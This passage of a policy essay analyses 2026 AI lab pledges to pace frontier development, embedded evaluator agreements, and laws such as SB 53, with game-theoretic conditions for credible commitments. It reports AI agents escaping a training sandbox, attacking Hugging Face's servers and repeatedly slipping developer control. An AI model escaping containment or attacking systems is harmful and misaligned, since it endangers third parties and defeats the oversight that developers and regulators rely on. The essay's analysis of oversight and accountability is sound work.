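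The essay was therefore not a promise that Anthropic would slow down. Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, and Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days later. The release was consistent with the essay, which ruled out little. The commitment to give evaluators access was more credible. It required Anthropic to give up some secrecy and staff time, the evaluators could report whether they had received access, and a company with something to hide would have had more to lose by offering it.

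Amodei also argued that a slowdown would be more useful now than in 2023, when people first called for one. The models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out serious attacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about such dangers. Current models can do both, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the safety threshold now rises faster during a pause. If Amodei is right and labs use the extra time for safety research, pacing is easier to sustain than it used to be.

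Altman responded to the essay in a post, quoted in Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, that said "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems. But neither he nor the other rivals who endorsed the essay named a speed that outsiders could compare with what their companies did next, so they risked little by endorsing it. A lab that wanted its competitors to slow down while it caught up would have had at least as much reason to endorse the essay.

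OpenAI's conduct later that month is better evidence. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped the training sandbox meant to isolate it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). On September 28 it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

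A halted rollout is much easier to verify than a halted training run because customers can see that the model hasn't arrived. It also costs the company sales. But OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior, and even a company that cared only about money might hesitate to sell a product that did things its customers hadn't asked for. Staff objections make this commercial motive less likely to be the full explanation, since a reckless company could have overruled its staff.

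### Two governments respond

The second and third steps of Amodei's plan needed governments. The White House accord of September 29 supported outside checks on AI companies but did not limit how fast they could develop AI. The American government therefore took up the part of the plan that companies could already carry out alone and left out the coordination that companies say antitrust law makes difficult.

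The White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline requires very little of either government. Neither can easily verify that the other is using it honestly, because silence could mean either that nothing has gone wrong or that nobody has reported it. A government that intended to race would still want a hotline, if only to hear about the other country's accidents. The hotline could still be useful, since early news of an accident might persuade both countries that the hazard is higher than they had thought.

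The Global Times' charge that Amodei wanted to hold China back is also cheap talk. Even a government privately willing to negotiate might let a state newspaper print such a charge to improve its bargaining position.

China's objection has some support in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which they think might also apply to competition between the two countries. In their pacing strategy, the follower races until it has caught up. Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead and its controls on chip exports while it seeks China's cooperation, so China would have to slow down while still behind. China might agree if it feared a disaster enough or received something in return, but the model's pacing strategy doesn't include such an arrangement.

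### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic had asked others to slow down, and on November 30 Amodei announced that it would also delay its own work. Pretraining, the first stage of training, would start at least six weeks late for its next model, moving from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. No particular incident prompted the decision.

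Amodei said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did a year earlier.

The actual loss is probably less, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. But the company is also moving well over 100 people toward security, alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and dozens had already moved from teams that train and run its models. Those people can't spend the same hours making the next model more capable.

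A reckless lab would also want to do some of this work. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and made the weights of its most sensitive models harder to steal. A reckless lab would protect its weights too, since a theft could quickly erase its lead. Time spent on alignment is better evidence of caution, but Anthropic didn't say how it would divide the six weeks.

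Outsiders can't easily verify the six-week delay, as Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. They never saw the original November date and won't see training begin. A lab running late for ordinary reasons could call the same delay a safety measure.

The post also supplies the best evidence that the delay is real, which is Anthropic's October 26 filing for its share offering. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in such a filing can bring legal penalties, so faking the claim would have been legally risky. Part of the news on November 30 was therefore already five weeks old.

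Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day, so investors didn't seem to mind the delay. The rise is weak evidence of their view, though, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and investors could have read about the delay in October. If investors regard delays as harmless or even attractive, a company gives up less by announcing one, and the announcement is weaker evidence of restraint.

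The delay is probably more informative than anything the labs said in September, but it is hard to know whether a reckless lab would have been less than three quarters as likely as a careful one to delay. January may provide a better test, because if a competitor has moved ahead by then and Anthropic still extends the delay, a desire for publicity or better security will be a less convincing explanation.

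### A two-week wait and a hold on releases

Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make future models more capable, though it can use it for safety work. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

Such a wait slows a lab more if the lab builds each generation faster. Suppose a lab can't start on the next generation until it is allowed to use the latest model. If a generation takes six months, a 14-day wait reduces the number of generations per year by about 7%. If AI systems shorten that to four weeks, the same wait reduces the number from 13 a year to about nine, and a 60-day wait would reduce it to about four. The rule therefore slows Anthropic little today. If AI began to build its own successors quickly, which is the situation Amodei fears, the rule would slow Anthropic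 much more, and Anthropic would be most tempted to drop it.

The company decides which work counts as safety research, and hasn't said whether outsiders will check that it observes the 14 days. A lab that intended to race could announce the same rule and interpret it loosely.

The third measure is easier to observe. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. Business Today describes this as a hold on some frontier models until Anthropic can better detect and prevent misuse. The hold costs Anthropic revenue, and customers will notice if it ends. But it doesn't slow internal development, and it can weaken pacing by making a lab's progress harder for rivals to follow. A lab that holds back a model for safety can avoid this by telling its rivals what the model can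 do, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

Amodei thinks good practices can spread without an enforcer. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising access to embedded evaluators. But recruits can't judge a delay that nobody outside the company can see, so recruiting pressure should work better for visible practices than for restraint in training.

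Amodei made one larger promise, that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The newsletter thezvi objected that he hadn't explained how the company would know. Without a stated trigger, outsiders could never show that Anthropic had broken the promise, so Anthropic risked nothing by making it.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the first threshold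 would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behavior.

The two men wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control of the future by building it, but the proposal gave no figure for the first limit. It also didn't say who would check that labs obeyed or what would happen to one that didn't, as Constantin noted. OpenAI can therefore keep its word without slowing down, and a company that meant to race could have signed the same text.

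The proposal includes a way to measure progress, which a future agreement would need. OpenAI favors using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score is better. OpenAI has published its models' scores, which gives rivals some new information about its progress.

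But outsiders can't verify those scores, because they come from OpenAI's internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Pachocki, who proposed the measure in an essay on November 22, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between labs. One reason is that models divide text into pieces of different sizes. A model with a perplexity of 100 per word would score only 10 per piece if it split every word in two, even though it predicted the text equally well.

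Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could stay under a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable by letting them reason for longer. The other tests would have to detect this, and the labs would have to agree on those tests before they knew which lab would reach the limit first.

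## Making a pledge checkable and costly to break

A limit on perplexity would restrain a lab only if outsiders could tell when the lab had exceeded it, and if exceeding it then cost the lab more than it gained. The same is true of any promise to hold back. Let *d* be the chance that others discover a breach, *F* what the lab then loses, and *G* what it gains by breaking its word. The lab does better to keep its word if

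*d* × *F* > *G*.

In the small game, a reckless Lab A (*t* = 5) that has promised to hold back gets 4 by keeping its promise and 5 by racing, so *G*, its gain from breaking the promise, is 1. A penalty of 1.5 is enough to stop it if others are certain to discover the breach. If they discover only half of all breaches, A expects to lose 0.75 and races, so the penalty has to exceed 2 to stop it. If they discover one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10, twice the most that A can get from the game.

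A is penalized only if someone notices the breach, reports it to a person who can punish it, and persuades that person to act. Suppose evaluators notice 80% of breaches and are free to report 70% of those, and a prosecutor acts on half of the reports. Then *d* is only 28%, and the penalty has to exceed about 3.6.

An honest lab may also be penalized by mistake. If this happens with probability *e*, the lab has less to gain from honesty, and the condition becomes (*d* − *e*) × *F* > *G*. With *d* at 60% and *e* at 10%, the penalty has to exceed 2 × *G* instead of 1.7 × *G*. Vague wording lowers *d* because a guilty lab can argue its way out, and raises *e* because an honest lab can face accusations it didn't expect.

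*d* is probably low now. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and realized it only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. California has since sued OpenAI. *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report on the complaint in An ninh Thủ đô, cites it as saying that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents. If that is right, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements knew of about a third. These incidents were accidents, and a company would have more reason to hide a promise it had broken on purpose.

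### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September mainly to make other pledges verifiable. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how well its models and training methods are aligned. They couldn't fine anyone, so a bad report would hurt the company only if customers, officials or staff could read it. The evaluators' right to publish therefore matters as much as what they can see.

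Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, but that Anthropic became more open during the talks. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reviews each agreement. Apollo's terms are the most detailed, so the table mostly uses them for comparison.

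| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff with company computers and office space | Six from Apollo for four months. Transluce has six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data and records for each agreed topic |
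| Conversations | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories defined in advance | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
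| Right to object | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions |

The rules on conversations may matter most. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a colleague skipped a safety test. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, and readers may draw conclusions from it, as customers do when a lab withholds its test results. But the engineer may never speak up. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Assessors also can't read the company's internal Slack messages.

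Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and many researchers think these terms fall well short. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers the main task in Amodei's proposal, checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. METR's first assessment covers misbehavior in a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). So if OpenAI broke its promise to halt development at a Critical threshold, or gave a safety team too few chips, these assessors might well never find out.

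Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the terms as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had asked colleagues why auditors were still bargaining over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised, and that nobody had a good answer. Being fired may have biased the researchers against OpenAI, but anyone can compare the promise with the published terms.

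OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is plausible for a first attempt. The assessors will still see a good deal, including source code, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems, according to the company's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

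Anthropic's terms are better on nearly every point, though thezvi doubts that they amount to full employee-like access either. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that METR's team can't normally see how the models are built, because Anthropic fears leaks if evaluators also work for its competitors. The team also can't share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR is the only organization with this level of access. SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

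Six people can also review only a limited amount of material. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that such a small team "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of its time just keeping up. When METR and another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, three researchers had six days at OpenAI. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's.

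A small team can still deter a long breach. If it has a 20% chance of noticing a breach in any given month, a lab that cheats for six months has a 74% chance of getting caught, and a penalty above 1.4 is enough to deter a reckless Lab A. To deter a one-month breach, the penalty would have to exceed 5. Permanent evaluators are therefore much more useful than occasional visitors, since a lab that knows its assessors will leave after six weeks can delay cheating until then.

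The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient. A government could remove that reason too by assigning the evaluators itself.

### Laws that make a company follow its own framework

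California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026 and turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains the largest models to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The developer must also publish a report on each new model that includes its assessments of catastrophic risk. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

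The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI takes in roughly every ten minutes. Suppose a company could earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model before its promised safeguards were ready, and thought the state had a 50% chance of proving a breach. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to outweigh the gain on average, so the state would need to prove more than 200 violations, each fined at the maximum. A court's finding that the company had broken its safety promises might hurt it more than the fine, especially if customers or governments then avoided it.

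One way the law helps with discovery is by requiring critical safety incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But under the definition, as National Law Review summarizes it, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. An agent breaking into another company's servers without hurting anyone might therefore count only if it had deceived its own developer to get around safety controls.

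The other is protection for employees who report dangers or violations. If ten people know about a breach and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the state has a 65% chance of hearing about it. If fear of losing their jobs cuts each person's chance to 3%, the state's chance falls to 26%. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices a problem may have to risk their job to report it.

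New York and the European Union have similar rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that this version cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The EU's AI Act works partly through a voluntary code of practice, but the duties in the Act itself apply whether or not a company signs the code.

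| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| What the public sees | The framework, reports on new models, and reasons for major changes | The framework | A summary of the framework |
| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

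For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the European maximum fine is $1.5 billion. A breach that earned $100 million would lose money on average if the chance of a full fine were above 7%. But companies make their fuller European disclosures to regulators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes in a comparison with California. That may help the regulator, who can see what a company would never publish, but it gives rivals less reason to believe that the company is showing restraint.

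### Disputed breaches

The first alleged breach of SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "High" cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog, said the framework required extra safeguards against a misbehaving model at that level, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's defense that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, but admitted it had no definitive test of that ability.

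OpenAI published this clarification of its own promise in the safety report that came with the model, when the stricter reading would have been inconvenient. The explanation may be true, but a lab can always find some ambiguity in a document it wrote itself. Regulators could discourage this by holding companies to the stricter reading of unclear promises. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating.

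A second dispute followed in September. By then OpenAI had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for the California law and the European code. It sorts models into three tiers for three kinds of risk, including loss of control, but has no tiers for the fourth, harmful manipulation. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of Fortune's reporting, the Midas Project found no published tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that it complied with the law and had assessed both models under its Preparedness Framework. But the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control, so outsiders couldn't tell which safeguards the Frontier Governance Framework required for Astra.

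The text partly supports each side. OpenAI commits to documenting the results of its risk assessments in a report on each model, which favors the Midas Project. But it also says that it estimates risks with the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and a lawyer could argue that this wording excuses OpenAI from using them in some cases.

### A weaker document for the law

OpenAI says the legal document is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" and that its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further. OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, but in the legal document it promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi describes the two as one submission for the law and another "for real".

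If the law punishes a company for breaking promises in one document, the company has an obvious reason to put cautious wording there and its ambitious promises elsewhere. There is also an innocent reason to separate them, since a company may experiment more freely with a policy if no prosecutor will treat every revision as evidence. In either case, *F* for the stronger promise falls back to the reputational loss from breaking it.

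The European code requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which is meant to prevent weak ones. The code defines that term as more than existing best practice (quoted in METR, 2025). California's law has no such standard. It mostly requires a company to be honest about the level of caution it has chosen, so a lab can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

### Deception and public nuisance

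Laws against deceiving the public can apply to promises made outside those legal documents. When California sued OpenAI on November 16, it relied on two older areas of law, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI's spokesperson said in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major lab has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

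California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Taking only the profits wouldn't deter a reckless lab, because the lab would keep the gains from any breach the state never discovers. If Lab A gains 1 by racing and has to give it back half the time, it still gains 0.5 on average, so the state has to take more than the profit when it does discover a breach. A court order to change how the company tests its models could cost it more than either payment.

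Even a state with subpoena power may struggle to find out what happened. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for consumer protection and competition, disclosed its own inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on September 30, according to AI Central, a newsletter that regards the labs' safety campaign as regulatory capture. The inquiry concerns what the companies disclosed and how they contained their agents. The FTC plans to demand documents and testimony from executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, and from METR. This could reveal breaches that a company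 had hidden. It could also make companies more careful about what they let evaluators see, if they expect a government agency to ask for it later.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has called the labs' safety campaign a way to keep out competitors, so the agency may care as much about whether the companies exaggerated the danger as whether they exaggerated their precautions. In principle, a law against deception should punish both. But it is much easier to prove that a company lied about a test it ran last month than that it never intended to keep a promise about next year.

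### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 19, which raises the cost of some false statements. American securities fraud law also covers private companies, but a listed company has many more shareholders who can sue together, and its daily share price helps them show what they lost. If a share offering document contains an important false statement, buyers can usually hold the company liable without proving that it meant to mislead them. Investors suing over an essay or a blog post have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

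Shareholders can recover far more from a company than SB 53's fines. Suppose a company worth $500 billion claims to have paused training, and its shares fall 5% when the public learns that it hadn't. Shareholders would lose $25 billion, and if they recovered 1% of that, the company would pay $250 million.

This works best for claims about the past or present, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that it had chosen to delay training. Promises are harder to enforce. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had defrauded investors by publishing an ethics code that its chief executive then violated, because the code expressed aspirations and didn't guarantee that everyone would live up to them. A lab could defend a safety framework on similar grounds, especially if the framework describes its goals as "not hard commitments".

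Securities law also protects investors, whose interests may differ from the public's. If a lab secretly raced and its shares went up, its shareholders would have nothing to sue over, even though the danger to everyone else had grown. They might sue over a disaster, but the worst disasters could leave the company unable to pay. A company that fears lawsuits can also promise less, or say only that it "may" or "intends to" do something, so being publicly traded probably makes a lab's safety statements more accurate but less ambitious.

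### Who can change the promise

A company that can amend a pledge at will can change it instead of breaking it. Anthropic's board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it changes the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the trust has no veto. At OpenAI, several executives and the Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the legal department oversees the process. Major changes go to a safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The framework gives the committee "oversight" but doesn't specify whether it can reject a change.

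At both companies, the people who could block an amendment are part of the corporate structure. They may care a great deal about safety and still lose, as OpenAI's directors did in their 2023 fight with Altman when employees threatened to leave. Investors have more reason to push for a looser promise than to defend a strict one. California regulators can demand an explanation, but they cannot legally stop a company from weakening its framework.

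A company could give an outsider a veto over changes to its promise by putting the promise in a contract, for instance with a government that buys its models. The escrow arrangements that Patell and Guest discuss would go further, because the company would lose a deposit if it broke its promise.

A simpler device is to require advance notice. Lab A gains by racing only while Lab B is still holding back. If A has to announce that it is withdrawing its pledge and then wait long enough for B to change course, B will race too, and A will get 2 instead of the 4 it gets by keeping the pledge. Even a reckless A then has no reason to withdraw, and nobody has to fine it. Someone still has to make sure that A doesn't start racing before the notice period ends.

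California, by contrast, gives a company 30 days after a major change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. The company could therefore apply weaker rules for up to a month before rivals or the public read them. Requiring publication 90 days before a change took effect would give everyone else time to react, and would put little burden on an honest company except in an emergency.

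### Promises that labs make together

A joint pledge could include penalties that no lab can arrange alone. The labs might agree on how fast to develop AI, appoint a common inspector, and deny cheaters access to shared research or chips. American antitrust law makes much of this risky. It forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal with little inquiry into its purpose. An agreement to train fewer or smaller models looks similar. Jointly cutting off a rival could also bring a lawsuit, which is partly why the chemical industry didn't expel members that fell short.

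A good motive may not protect an agreement between labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on members bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The court rejected this defense because antitrust law doesn't allow competitors to decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

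AI companies have more freedom to agree on standards, because courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against any harm to competition. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body could define terms such as "adequate safeguards", which would make breaches easier to recognize and disputes like the one that followed GPT-5.3-Codex less likely. But smaller companies might complain that their largest competitors had written rules only they could afford to follow.

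Each lab can also make a promise by itself, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, because antitrust law restricts agreements between companies but lets each one slow down on its own. But if several labs talk to each other and then make matching promises, a court might infer an agreement. Sacks has a point that companies can use antitrust law as an excuse, since it doesn't prevent any of them from admitting inspectors or publishing the inspectors' findings.

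Congress could exempt agreements about safety from antitrust law, but it would then have to keep the labs from using their meetings to fix prices or divide up customers. It could instead set the limits itself. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. The labs then wouldn't need to agree with one another, and a regulator could fine a lab that went too fast, so its rivals wouldn't have to respond by speeding up.
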